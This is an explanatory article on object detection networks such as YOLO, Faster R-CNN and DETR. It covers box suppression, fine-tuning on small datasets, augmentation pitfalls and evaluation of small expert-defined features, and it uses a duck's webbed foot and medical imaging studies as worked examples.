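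YOLO needs only one pass because its last layers calculate all 588 numbers at once from the whole image. Each cell outputs the position and the name together, so the network doesn't have to cut out regions and classify them afterwards. The original YOLO processed 45 images per second and reached an mAP of 63.4% on PASCAL VOC 2007. Faster R-CNN reached 73.2% at 5 images per second, on a different graphics card. YOLO's speed matters for video, but someone with a few thousand bird photographs can wait for a slower detector.

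YOLO's coarse grid can miss small features because each cell has only one set of class probabilities. If a distant mallard fits inside one cell, the network can't report both its foot and its bill. Redmon and colleagues mention flocks of birds as a difficult case and identify badly placed boxes as YOLO's main source of error.

### Choosing among overlapping boxes

Both networks output many more boxes than there are features. A confidence threshold removes low-scoring boxes, but several high-scoring boxes may still lie on the same foot. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box with the same name that overlaps it by more than a chosen IoU, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

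Suppose a detector finds three "webbed foot" boxes in a new photograph of a duck with both feet in view. The confidence threshold and the IoU threshold for NMS are both 0.5.

| Box | Corners | Confidence | IoU with A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (212, 340) to (268, 391) | 0.94 | – | Kept |
| B | (220, 345) to (280, 395) | 0.81 | 0.61 | Deleted |
| C | (250, 345) to (310, 395) | 0.72 | 0.16 | Kept |

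All three boxes pass the confidence threshold. NMS keeps A and deletes B, a second box on the same foot. It also keeps C, which marks the other foot and overlaps A only a little. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a recent YOLO version, describes NMS as setting a box's score to 0 when its IoU with the highest-scoring box reaches a set overlap threshold.

NMS doesn't distinguish a duplicate from a box on a second foot. If the duck stood with one foot almost behind the other, the two correct boxes could have an IoU of 0.6, and NMS would delete one of them. Raising the IoU threshold to 0.7 would preserve both correct boxes, but duplicates such as B would also remain. Girshick applies NMS to each name separately, so if one foot had a "webbed foot" box and a "lobed foot" box, NMS would keep both. The person or rule that uses the detections must then resolve the contradiction.

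The right confidence threshold depends on the purpose. To calculate AP, researchers keep almost every box, because AP depends on how the detector ranks them. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) evaluated YOLO models at a threshold of 0.01. A birdwatcher using that threshold would see boxes all over the photograph. For everyday use, a project should use its validation images to choose a higher threshold, based on whether missed feet or false detections do more harm.

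### Current YOLO versions and transformer detectors

YOLO has changed considerably since 2015. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version from the company that also develops YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. It uses grids at three scales instead of one coarse grid. At the usual input size of 640 × 640 pixels, the grids have 80 × 80 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 8,400 positions. For each position, the model predicts the distances to the four sides of a box and a score for each feature name, without using anchor boxes of preset sizes. Two features therefore need six numbers per position.

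During training, the grid positions inside an annotated box are candidates for detecting the feature. At this input size, the mallard's foot is about 38 × 32 pixels and contains around 19 positions of the finest grid. Those positions are 8 pixels apart, so a foot only 6 pixels wide can fall between them, and under the older rule it then contributed nothing to training. YOLO26 enlarges such small boxes when it selects candidates but still trains the network to predict the original box. Users of older versions can avoid the problem by enlarging the images or cutting them into tiles.

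YOLO26 also works without NMS by default. It trains two sets of output layers together. The first set learns from up to ten positions per annotated feature, which gives it plenty of examples. The second learns from exactly one position per feature, so it learns not to output duplicates. Users normally run only the second set, but the first can still be used with NMS and is usually slightly more accurate.

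NMS is still relevant because many projects use older versions of YOLO. Sahingoz, Karatas Baydogmus and Kugu (2026), in *A Systematic Literature Review of You Only Look Once Architectures*, reviewed 93 healthcare studies and found that YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were the most common versions.

A second family of detectors uses the transformer, a network design in which every part of the input can exchange information with every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, DETR. It has a fixed number of "object queries", which are learned sets of numbers. DETR uses each query to collect information from the whole image and output either one labelled box or "no object".

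During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated feature with exactly one query. It chooses the pairs that match best overall, where a pair matches better if the query gives the correct name a high probability and its box fits well. Suppose DETR has 100 queries and two of them put a box on the mallard's foot, the only annotated feature in the image. The algorithm pairs the better one with the annotation, and the other 99 must learn to output "no object". Duplicates therefore increase the loss during training, so DETR doesn't need NMS afterwards. As in Faster R-CNN, the loss combines −ln(p) for the correct answer with a box error. DETR's box error includes a measure based on IoU, which treats small and large boxes more equally.

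The original DETR trained slowly and did worse than Faster R-CNN on small objects. Its successors are faster and more accurate, but small objects remain difficult. In *Le-DETR* (2026), the largest version scores an AP of 71.4 on large COCO objects and 38.1 on small ones. YOLOv8-L has a similar gap in the same comparison, at 69.8 and 35.5.

Robinson and colleagues tested detectors on Roboflow100-VL, a set of 100 varied datasets, which is closer to training on bird feet. Their medium-sized RF-DETR averaged an AP of 61.7, and the medium YOLO11 averaged 57.0. Larger YOLO models did no better. For small objects, they report 35.8 for RF-DETR and 7.3 for YOLO11, but the YOLO11 figure looks unreliable because the model's overall score of 57.0 is higher than each of its scores for small, medium and large objects. Three of the five researchers work for Roboflow, which makes RF-DETR, so an independent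 comparison would be more convincing. COCO scores may not be enough to choose a detector either, because D-FINE, another DETR successor, slightly beat RF-DETR on COCO when both models were medium-sized, but scored lower on the 100 datasets.

### Why a few hundred images can be enough

Detectors have millions of weights, and 300 photographs with two feet each contain only 600 examples of a foot, so training from random starting weights would probably fail. Projects instead start with a pretrained network, which has already been trained on a much larger collection. It already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so it only has to learn from the new photographs which combinations make a webbed foot.

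Girshick started with networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. He replaced the final layer with new layers that output the detector's own classes and box adjustments, then continued training on images annotated with boxes, a step called fine-tuning. Redmon and colleagues spent about a week pretraining YOLO's first 20 layers on ImageNet, but a new project can download pretrained weights.

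Pretraining on images with boxes also helps. When Ren and colleagues added COCO to their training data, mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 73.2% to 78.8%. But COCO includes all 20 PASCAL classes, so the network had seen more examples of the same objects. Neither dataset labels webbed feet, so a webbed-foot detector may benefit less.

More recent detectors can pretrain on unlabelled images. RF-DETR, for example, starts from DINOv2, a network that learned from a large collection of them. Replacing an older pretrained network with DINOv2 raised COCO AP from 51.6 to 53.6, and Robinson and colleagues report that the change helped significantly on small datasets.

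Fine-tuning can also erase general patterns the network learned in pretraining, especially with few images, because large changes to the weights can fit the details of those images. A low learning rate can help prevent this by limiting how much each training step changes the weights. Carion and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the pretrained part of DETR than for the new part.

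Another precaution is freezing, which keeps some layers fixed during fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues froze the first four of the 13 convolutional layers in their larger network, mainly to save memory. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, which are as useful for feet as for cars. Freezing every layer would prevent the later ones from adapting to the new features. Girshick blames fixed convolutional layers for limiting the accuracy of an earlier detector. A small project can compare results on its validation images with different numbers of layers frozen.

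Pretraining works best when the new images resemble the pretraining images, so it suits bird photographs, which are similar to much of ImageNet, better than microscope slides. A pretrained network also responds to backgrounds such as water and grass, so during fine-tuning the detector can learn to rely on these as easily as on the annotated feature.

### Augmentations that help and ones that destroy the feature

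Augmentation randomly changes the training images so that the detector trains on more varied examples. If the software mirrors the mallard photograph from left to right, it must also move the foot's box, from between 210 and 270 pixels from the left edge to between 730 and 790. Girshick used only this flip. Redmon and colleagues also changed the scale and position by up to 20%, and the exposure and saturation by a factor of up to 1.5.

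Every augmentation assumes that the label is still correct afterwards. That assumption usually holds for "bird", but it can fail for a more specific feature:

| Change | How it can make a label wrong |
|---|---|
| Colour or brightness | "Orange legs" turn brown, or "black beak" turns grey |
| Left-right flip | A feature defined by its side, such as a mark on the left wing, switches sides |
| Upside-down flip | The detector learns to accept upside-down features, such as reflections |
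| Crop | The box still contains toes, but the webbing is outside the image |
| Shrinking or blurring | The skin between the toes is no longer visible |

As an example of the third problem, Robinson and colleagues say a self-driving car's person detector shouldn't train on upside-down images, because it might then detect people in puddles. A webbed-foot detector would have the same trouble with a duck reflected in a calm lake. The researchers limited their own augmentation to left-right flips and random crops.

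Training software often changes image colours by default, so these settings are worth checking before training a detector for a feature defined by colour. An easy test is to show an annotator 50 augmented images without their labels. If she no longer marks "orange legs" where the training data has a box, the colour augmentation should be weaker or switched off.

### What the loss rewards and what it leaves free

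All of these losses compare the network's outputs with the annotations. They are lower when a box has the correct position and label, but they don't measure which pixels the network used to predict it. Two detectors that give the same outputs on every training image therefore have the same loss, even if one relies on the webbing and the other on the lake.

The networks can also use much of the image outside the box. In the larger network that Ren and colleagues tested, each prediction of the region proposal network draws on an area of 228 by 228 pixels. The mallard's foot fills about 6% of that area, and the rest could be water. In YOLO, every prediction can use the whole image. The textbook chapter *Object Detection* notes that "there's no locality constraint", which is deliberate, because a large object extends beyond one grid cell. DETR's queries can also use the whole image.

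Faster R-CNN's second stage looks at one region at a time, but it can still use the region's surroundings. It cuts regions out of the feature map, not the photograph, and each cell of that map already contains information from the surrounding pixels. Girshick writes that a region's input often spans the entire image. Even so, *Object Detection* describes two-stage detectors as classifying small patches in isolation, and Redmon and colleagues claim that Fast R-CNN mistakes background for objects because it can't see the larger context. Cutting regions out of the photograph, as the original R-CNN did, would remove the surroundings but make the detector much slower.

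Context can improve accuracy. YOLO makes less than half as many background errors as Fast R-CNN, which Redmon and colleagues attribute to YOLO's use of context. But when a detector can use context, it is harder to know why it labeled something "webbed foot".

The box error does limit how the network can find the foot. A detector that used only the water couldn't place a tight box, because the lake covers much of the photograph and doesn't show where the foot is. It needs information from the foot or something nearby, such as the leg. The loss puts much less constraint on how the detector names the foot. A detector can find feet by their shape and name them by their surroundings, and the loss can penalise this only if the training set includes exceptions, such as a crow at the water's edge.

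## How well are expert-named features detected from small training sets?

Most published detectors are trained to find whole objects, such as cars or cells. In a smaller group of studies, mostly in medicine, researchers train detectors on the parts and patterns that specialists use to make a diagnosis. The scores range from nearly perfect to very poor. They depend partly on the features themselves, but also on the annotations, the test images and the scoring rule.

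### Structures in skin and signs under the microscope

*Automatic Localization of Five Relevant Dermoscopic Structures Based on YOLOv8* (Chabi Adjobo, Sanda Mahama and colleagues, 2023) used 2,594 magnified skin images from a public competition, in which experts had outlined five structures. A pigment network is a honeycomb of brown lines, and a negative network has pale lines around darker patches. Globules are round, dark clumps, streaks are lines that project from the edge of a lesion, and milia-like cysts are small whitish dots. The researchers used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

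They trained a separate model for each structure, mainly because some structures are much rarer than others. In a single model, the 1,523 images with a pigment network could outweigh the 100 with streaks. They also mention that the structures are small and complex, and that one structure can appear in several places in an image. But separate models don't add examples, so if the streak images were spread evenly across the data split, the streak model still had only about 70 of them to train on. The researchers list the need for five models as a limitation.

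| Structure | Images that show it | Precision | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 1,523 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Milia-like cysts | 682 | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.976 |
| Globules | 603 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Negative network | 191 | 0.940 | 0.871 | 0.915 |
| Streaks | 100 | 0.996 | 0.942 | 0.981 |

The negative network scored lowest on every measure. Chabi Adjobo and colleagues conclude that the common structures did better, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, because streaks were rarer than the negative network and still scored higher.

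There are three reasons to be cautious about these scores. The researchers define AP as the average of precision and recall, which isn't the usual definition and doesn't match their own table (for cysts it would give 0.941, not 0.976). Their average recall of 0.938 is far above the 0.534 and 0.693 they quote for two earlier methods, one of which won the previous year's competition and so was probably tested on different images. Scores this close to 1 are also surprising for structures that dermatologists often disagree about.

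Detectors performed much worse in a study of vaginal smears. In *Interpretable detection-based image classification for differential diagnosis of vaginal discharge*, Sookkhee, Wongtapin and colleagues (2026) photographed stained slides by holding a smartphone to a microscope's eyepiece. Annotators marked five signs, each pointing to one diagnosis. The researchers trained YOLO26 and RT-DETR, a fast successor to DETR, on 1,003 images of old teaching slides and tested both on 514 images of slides from later hospital patients, so no patient appeared in both sets.

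| Sign | Points to | Training boxes | Test boxes | YOLO26 AP | RT-DETR AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trichomonas* parasites | Trichomoniasis | 107 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Paired bacteria inside white blood cells | Gonorrhoea | 553 | 281 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Clue cells (surface cells covered in bacteria) | Bacterial vaginosis | 1,089 | 482 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Lactobacilli attached to surface cells | Healthy flora | 1,782 | 1,195 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
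| Pseudohyphae (chains of long yeast cells) | Yeast infection | 643 | 1,267 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

These scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5. The paper's table of per-sign scores lists the box counts of the validation set, but the scores average to the overall test result, so the mistake is probably in the counts.

The sign with the fewest training boxes got the best score, and the sign with the most was among the worst. However, the parasite's score of 0.75 may overstate how well the detector recognises it. The laboratory used a different stain, Giemsa, for slides with suspected trichomoniasis, so the detector could have learned to associate the parasite with the colour of the slide. It still had to find something parasite-like to box, but it could have avoided many false detections by rarely marking parasites on the other slides.

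### YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same lesion

In *Determining the Presence and Size of Shoulder Lesions in Sows*, Bery, Brown-Brandl and colleagues (2023) compared detectors on a single feature, the pressure sores that sows develop over the shoulder blade. They annotated 824 overhead photographs of 70 sows, used 80% for training, and fine-tuned two sizes each of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The YOLO models did better, and the best of them, a medium-sized YOLOv5, reached an AP of 0.92 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and produced fewer false detections than Faster R-CNN.

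Bery and colleagues suggest that a two-stage detector may need more data, which is plausible, but differences in set-up could also explain the result. They describe the Faster R-CNN networks as pretrained on ImageNet classification, whereas YOLO models usually start from weights already trained to predict boxes on COCO. They also report only the 80:20 ratio for the split. With about 12 photographs per sow, a random split would put nearly every sow in both sets, which would make all the scores too high.

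Changing Faster R-CNN's settings can greatly affect its score. In *Object detection for automatic cancer cell counting in zebrafish xenografts*, Albuquerque, Vanneschi and colleagues (2021) preferred it to YOLO for small, crowded cells. They raised its AP from 71% to 85% by adjusting the anchors, the number of proposals and the augmentation, among other things. They had only 97 images, but each contained about 177 cells on average, which gave them about 17,000 examples, whereas 97 photographs of single ducks would show fewer than 200 feet.

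*OPTIFARM*, a benchmark of detectors for potato quality, trained a Faster R-CNN under the same conditions as its YOLO models. On photographs from a second site, Faster R-CNN had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the best YOLO. The large YOLOv9 model scored about the same as Faster R-CNN. Some of the best YOLO's lead will be luck, because it was the best of many configurations and Faster R-CNN had only one. These results give a small project no strong reason to rule out either design, and training both on the same 300 images takes little extra work once the images have boxes.

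### Why small features score badly

Bery and colleagues' best sow detector had an AP of 0.92, which fell to 0.48 when they averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The lesions are small in the photographs because the cameras hang about 2.5 metres above the floor. A bar 25.4 mm thick covers 15 pixels, so a lesion 20 mm across is about 12 pixels wide.

Suppose the detector puts a box of exactly the right size on such a lesion, but 4 pixels too far right and 4 too far down. The two boxes share 8 × 8 = 64 square pixels and together cover 144 + 144 − 64 = 224, so

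IoU = 64 / 224 ≈ 0.29.

The box fails at 0.5, although it is less than 7 mm off in each direction and a person looking at the sow would accept it. More generally, if a square box of width s is off by d pixels each way, then

IoU = (s − d)² / (2s² − (s − d)²).

Solving this for d gives the largest shift that each threshold allows:

| IoU threshold | 12-pixel box | 120-pixel box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 pixels | 8.9 pixels |
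| 0.5 | 2.2 pixels | 22 pixels |
| 0.25 | 4.4 pixels | 44 pixels |
| 0.1 | 6.9 pixels | 69 pixels |

Annotators can't reliably draw a box to within one pixel, so an IoU threshold of 0.75 on a 12-pixel feature mostly measures noise in the annotations. Errors in box size have a similar effect. A box that leaves a 3-pixel margin on every side of a 12-pixel feature is 18 pixels wide, so it contains the whole feature but fails with an IoU of 144 / 324 ≈ 0.44.

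Larger images help if the detector's error stays about the same in pixels. With the same 4-pixel shift, a 24-pixel box has an IoU of 0.53 and passes. In practice, the benefit varies by detector. When Sookkhee and colleagues raised the input size from 640 to 1,280 pixels, RT-DETR's mAP rose from 0.33 to 0.38, but YOLO26's peaked at 800 pixels.

### Looser thresholds and centre distance

One remedy is to lower the IoU required to count a detection as correct. *Identifying phenotype-genotype-function coupling in 3D organoid imaging* reports that a YOLOv3 model for finding organoids, which are small clumps of cultured tissue, had an mAP of 0.67 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.25 on the same test images. Organoids are whole objects, but mAP is calculated the same way for features.

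A loose threshold also accepts boxes that are much too large. At 0.25, a box with four times the area of the foot passes if it contains the foot. At 0.1, it can have ten times the area, most of which might be water. In a crowded image, a box can also match the wrong neighbour.

Centre distance suits small features better. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies close enough to the centre of the annotated box, for example within half that box's width. In the sow example, the centres are √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 pixels apart and the limit is 6, so the detection passes. The rule ignores size, so a box around the whole duck would pass if its centre fell on the foot. Also reporting the ratio of predicted to annotated width would reveal such cases.

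Some projects mark features with points instead of boxes. *Deep learning for accurate B-line detection and localization in lung ultrasound imaging* (Okila, Katumba and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier network that marks the starting point of each B-line, a bright vertical streak that can indicate fluid in the lung. Its F1 score was 0.65, and points for neighbouring lines sometimes merged. Points are quick to annotate and sufficient for counting, but they don't show how much of the image a feature covers.

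Before loosening the matching rule, scoring a detector at several IoU thresholds can show whether misplaced boxes are the problem. Sookkhee and colleagues scored their detectors this way. RT-DETR's highest recall rose from 0.48 at an IoU of 0.7 to 0.89 at 0.1, so it put a box near most of the annotated signs. But the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.42 at 0.1, not much above its mAP of 0.38 at 0.5, so many of its boxes matched no annotation even under the looser rule.

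Some of those unmatched boxes may be correct. The annotators marked only clear, representative examples of each sign, so a correctly detected but faint pseudohypha would count as a false positive. An expert could review a sample of the unmatched boxes to estimate how often this happens.

Sookkhee and colleagues asked eight clinicians and microbiologists to rate only the most confident box from each detector on 20 images. For both detectors, about 85% of the ratings were "good" or "excellent". However, the raters agreed only slightly more than chance (alpha of 0.13 and 0.09), and a detector's most confident box is likely to be one of its best. Even so, the ratings suggest that an AP of 0.15 should not be read as "wrong 85% of the time". The raters also preferred boxes that covered a whole structure, which IoU may penalise.

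### A small set is also a small test

A project that annotates 300 images might keep 60 for testing, and a rarer feature might appear in them only 50 times. If the detector finds 45 of the 50, its recall is 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range of true recall values that fit this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

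Here p is the observed recall (0.9), n is the number of features (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is

(0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 79% to 96%.

So the detector might miss anywhere from one foot in 25 to one in five. The test set would need nearly 400 feet to narrow the interval to about three percentage points either way.

The same arithmetic applies to the skin study. A tenth of its 100 images with streaks is ten. Even if streaks were found in all ten, the true rate could still be 72%, so the difference between 0.98 for streaks and 0.92 for the negative network may not mean much.

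Tests with 100 positive cases are fairly imprecise. In *Identification of TFCC substructure injury in wrist MRI using computer vision*, a YOLO11 model recognised 79 of 100 cases of injury to a group of wrist ligaments, with a confidence interval of 71% to 87%. A resident radiologist recognised 74 and a more senior one 87. Over all 200 test images, the researchers found a statistically significant difference in performance between the model and the senior radiologist, but not between the model and the resident.

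Small tests also make it hard to choose between detectors. Suppose detector A finds 45 of the 50 feet and detector B finds 41, with 39 found by both. Then only A finds six and only B finds two. If the detectors were equally good, each of these eight feet would be equally likely to be found by either one, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. Finding four more feet is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

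The Wilson formula also assumes that the 50 features are independent, but feet of the same bird are not. A common correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of features per bird and ρ is the correlation between results for the same bird. If the 50 feet come from five birds, m is 10. With an assumed ρ of 0.3, the 50 feet carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 64% to 98%.

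Sookkhee and colleagues' 514 test images came from only 96 specimens, nine of which had the parasite. They estimated uncertainty by resampling images, which gave an interval of 0.36 to 0.41 for RT-DETR's mAP. Resampling whole specimens would probably have given a wider interval that better reflected the uncertainty.

### Images from another site

All these intervals describe performance on more images of the same kind, not on images from another hospital or another lake. Mohideen, Prakash and Priyadharshini (2026), in *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection*, name differences in equipment, imaging protocols and annotation standards as reasons why a model can do worse on a new dataset. Different annotation standards can change the score even if the images are identical, because the new annotators may draw different boxes.

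*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* tested a YOLOv11 model on children's hip X-rays from its own source and from an outside site. The model detected 62 of 73 fracture cases (85%) in the first test and 21 of 26 (81%) in the second. With only 26 cases, the Wilson interval for the second rate runs from 62% to 91%, so the true rate at the outside site could be slightly higher than the 85% in the first test or more than 20 points lower.

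Other detectors have lost far more accuracy on external data. *Fully automated volumetry of ventricular subregions on computed tomography* used YOLO to find parts of the brain's ventricles, its fluid-filled chambers. The training set had over 9,500 image slices, yet mAP fell from 0.73 on held-out slices to 0.27 on external ones. The drop varied widely by part, from 0.83 to 0.68 for the fourth ventricle and from 0.70 to 0.03 for the third. These are anatomical parts rather than signs of disease, but they are named, located features in the same sense, and the large training set did not prevent the drop. In *OPTIFARM*, by contrast, Faster R-CNN's AP over the strict range of thresholds fell only from 0.85 to 0.79 at the second site.

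These results vary so much that a score from one site is a poor predictor of the score at another. A few dozen annotated images from the new site can't measure recall precisely, but they would reveal a drop as severe as the one for the third ventricle.

### Which features need few examples

The features that detectors learned from few examples tend to be compact, distinct and consistent in appearance. The clearest case is the *Trichomonas* parasite, learned from 107 boxes, although the different stain may have helped. The paired bacteria reached an AP of about 0.65 from 553 boxes without that advantage. *Artificial Intelligence for Microbial Colony Analysis*, a review of a neighbouring field, similarly reports that detectors do well when colonies are separate and stand out, and that boxes become less informative when colonies are tiny, merge or run off the edge of the plate.

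A detector can still learn a long, thin feature if the feature is regular. B-lines are straight and bright and always start at the lining of the lung. *Artificial intelligence for lung ultrasound interpretation*, a systematic review, lists a YOLO model that was trained on 309 images and reached a sensitivity of 81% and a precision of 92%. Okila and colleagues used polygons that follow the line instead of rectangles, and report a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.95. Pseudohyphae are also long and thin, but they bend, break up and overlap, and both smear detectors did badly on them after training on 1,003 images of all kinds.

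Features that vary in appearance are harder still to detect. "Healthy flora" covers many densities and arrangements of bacteria, and clue cells have irregular outlines. Sookkhee and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to this variety than to the imbalance between signs. Their experiments support this, since showing the rarer signs more often or giving them more weight raised RT-DETR's mAP only from 0.354 to 0.356 and 0.358. The pigment network seems to be an exception, since it is spread out and variable but scored 0.99. But it had over 1,500 images, and the doubts about that study's scores apply here too.

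Detectors also have difficulty with features that differ from a common lookalike by one small detail. In *Decoupling Detection and Classification to Improve Morphological Phenotype Analysis*, YOLO and DETR-style detectors located blood cells well but classified their shapes poorly, particularly when two shapes were similar and one was rare. "Webbed foot" may be a feature of this kind. A foot on dry ground is compact and has clear edges, so a few hundred examples could well be enough to find feet. Telling webbed from unwebbed feet may take many more, because the difference is a strip of skin that may be only a few pixels wide.

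To find out how many examples a feature needs, a project can train detectors on 50, 100 and 200 of its images and score each one on the same validation set. If recall for "webbed foot" is still rising at 200 images, it is worth drawing more boxes, but if recall levelled off at 100, the definition or the image resolution is more likely to be the problem. Comparing different features can't show how many examples any one of them needs, because they differ in difficulty as well as in number of examples.

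## How does a location make a learned feature testable?

A predicted box marks a feature at a specific location, so it can be wrong even when the feature is present in the photograph. If a detector boxes a patch of ripples instead of a mallard's webbed foot, anyone looking at the photograph can see the error without knowing how the network works.

A box that passes the location test is better evidence if a wrong box would probably have failed. Suppose a photograph is 1,000 × 600 pixels and the annotator's box around a bird's foot is 60 × 50. A box of the same size placed at random would reach an IoU of 0.5 about once in 700 tries. If the feature were the whole bird, in a centred box of 600 × 400 pixels, a random box of the same size would pass about 70% of the time. Small features get lower scores than large ones, but a match on a small feature is much harder to get by chance.

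### Right or wrong presence, right or wrong place

Checking the answer for the whole image separately from the place gives four combinations:

| Presence | Place | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A box on the mallard's webbed foot | The detector found the foot, though it may have used the lake to name it |
| Right | Wrong | A box on ripples beside the mallard | The detector relies on something that goes with the feature, or was lucky |
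| Wrong | Right | A "webbed foot" box on a crow's foot, or a box on a duck's foot that scores just below the threshold | The detector finds feet but has trouble naming them, or the threshold is too high |
| Wrong | Wrong | A "webbed foot" box on a fallen leaf in a photograph without birds | The detector confuses the feature with a lookalike or with background |

An image-level score counts the first two rows as correct. This can favour the worse method, as in *Evaluation of reconstruction methods and image noise levels concerning visual assessment*, a study of simulated liver tumours in medical scans. Its main score ignored coordinates, so a reader who missed the tumour and marked a healthy spot in the same liver still got credit. Methods that led readers to mark the wrong spot more often therefore scored better.

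In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) scored one commercial program both by breast and by location. The program marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays and gives each a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 10 or more means the patient should return for further tests. It correctly flagged 282 of 318 breasts with cancer, but in five of those 282, its marks and scores were wrong for at least one tumour. In one breast, it missed an 8 mm tumour but gave a nearby healthy-looking spot a score of 47. In another, it marked the tumour but scored it only 7, and flagged the breast because of a different spot that scored 15.

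Such cases were rare, and the program failed to locate only 13 of 328 tumours. The location check was needed to establish that its breast-level results were mostly sound. The program's maker, Lunit, funded the study but had no part in producing it.

A prediction in the wrong place can also be a near miss. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes a test in which radiologists clicked where they thought a tumour was. Many of the clicks counted as wrong were close enough to suggest that the radiologist had some idea of the location. Likewise, a box that just misses the foot suggests imprecise placement, whereas a box in the middle of the lake suggests that the detector has learned the wrong thing. Both boxes fail the same IoU threshold, so someone has to look at the failures to tell them apart.

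The four rows don't cover photographs in which the detector outputs no box. Without a box, there is no location to check, so someone can notice a missed foot only if they already know it is there.

### An invented example with three models

Suppose a test set contains 200 bird photographs, each showing one foot. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance resembles that in the Waterbirds training set.

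| | At water | On land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed foot | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Foot without webbing | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Model A labels the whole image "webbed" whenever the photograph shows water. Model B is a detector that draws a box around the water and labels it "webbed foot". Model C is a detector that boxes webbed feet correctly, but only near water. To compare all three at image level, we count any "webbed foot" box as the answer "webbed".

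| Model | Image-level accuracy | Recall at IoU 0.5 | Recall at water | Recall on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 / 200 = 90% | no boxes | no boxes | no boxes |
| B | 180 / 200 = 90% | 0 / 100 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 10 |
| C | 190 / 200 = 95% | 90 / 100 | 90 / 90 | 0 / 10 |

Comparing Model B's boxes with the annotators' boxes reveals its error. If Model B boxes a lake that fills 1,000 × 300 pixels, and the annotators' box around the foot covers 3,000 pixels entirely inside it, the IoU is 3,000 / 300,000 = 0.01. Nobody has to suspect water beforehand, because the test would work equally well if the detector had boxed reeds, a jetty or the photographer's watermark.

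Model C passes the same test with a recall of 90% and no false detections. Its flaw appears only when someone calculates recall separately for water and land. The same comparison reveals Model A's flaw, since it labels all 90 webbed feet at water as "webbed" and none of the 10 on land. Someone has to suspect that water matters before splitting the photographs that way. A careful person might get the idea from Model C's ten misses, because all are on land. But if the test set had contained no ducks on land, Model C would have had a recall of 100% and no misses to examine.

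Training with image-level labels doesn't favour the foot over the lake either. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh et al., 2020) shows this with duck photographs. It treats an image as a set of patches and scores each kind of patch by how likely an image containing it is to show a duck. It proves that these scores can separate duck from background only if no background patch scores higher than a duck patch. If water is a more reliable sign of a duck than visible feet are, even perfectly estimated scores will be higher for the lake than for the feet.

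The invented photographs meet that condition if the network's view is too coarse to resolve the webbing. The network can then detect a foot but not whether it is webbed. A foot appears in all 200 photographs, and half of those are labelled "webbed", so "foot" predicts the label with a probability of only 0.5. Water predicts it with a probability of 0.9, because 90 of the 100 photographs with water are labelled "webbed". Adding 80 photographs of crows at the water's edge would lower the probability for water to 90 / 180 = 0.5. Choe and colleagues recommend adding such photographs, as well as more photographs of ducks with visible feet, but conclude that some location labels are unavoidable.

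Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether visual explanations offer another way to discover an unsuspected cue. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on an artificial cue, such as a text tag or a blurred background. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible cues.

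Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation (a saliency map, TCAV and a ranking of influential training images) helped people notice the problem. With the warning, only TCAV helped, and only when the cue was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* proposes a different way to measure explanations and argues that some may reveal unknown cues after all. Neither paper tested boxes, but a person who sees Model B put a "webbed foot" box around a lake doesn't need a warning to notice the problem.

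### Four tests, from weaker to stronger

| Test | Procedure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match to held-out boxes | Compare the detector's boxes with annotators' boxes on images that it did not train on | Precision and recall reach levels that the project set beforehand |
| 2. Recall by context | Group the annotated features by their surroundings and calculate recall for each group | Recall is similar in all groups, and each group is large enough to reveal a serious gap |
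| 3. Masking | Cover the feature, then cover the surroundings instead | The detection disappears in the first case and stays in the second |
| 4. New background | Move the bird, with its feet, to different surroundings | The box follows the foot, and its confidence barely changes |

The first two tests use ordinary photographs. The other two change one part of a photograph and keep the rest, so they give stronger evidence about what caused a detection. But the editing itself can disturb the detector, so these tests need controls.

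It helps to score location and naming separately. Choe and colleagues do this because the usual localisation score counts an image as correct only if both are right. A project with separate names for webbed and unwebbed feet can first match the detector's boxes to held-out boxes, ignoring the names, and then check the names of the matched boxes. If the detector finds 98% of feet but misnames a quarter of those, more precise boxes won't fix the naming errors.

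In the invented example, recall differs so much between land and water that ten photographs on land are enough to show the gap. The detector found 0 of 10 feet on land and 90 of 90 at water, so the 95% Wilson intervals for recall are 0% to 28% on land and 96% to 100% at water. Smaller gaps need more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 70%, a project needs about 60 feet in each group.

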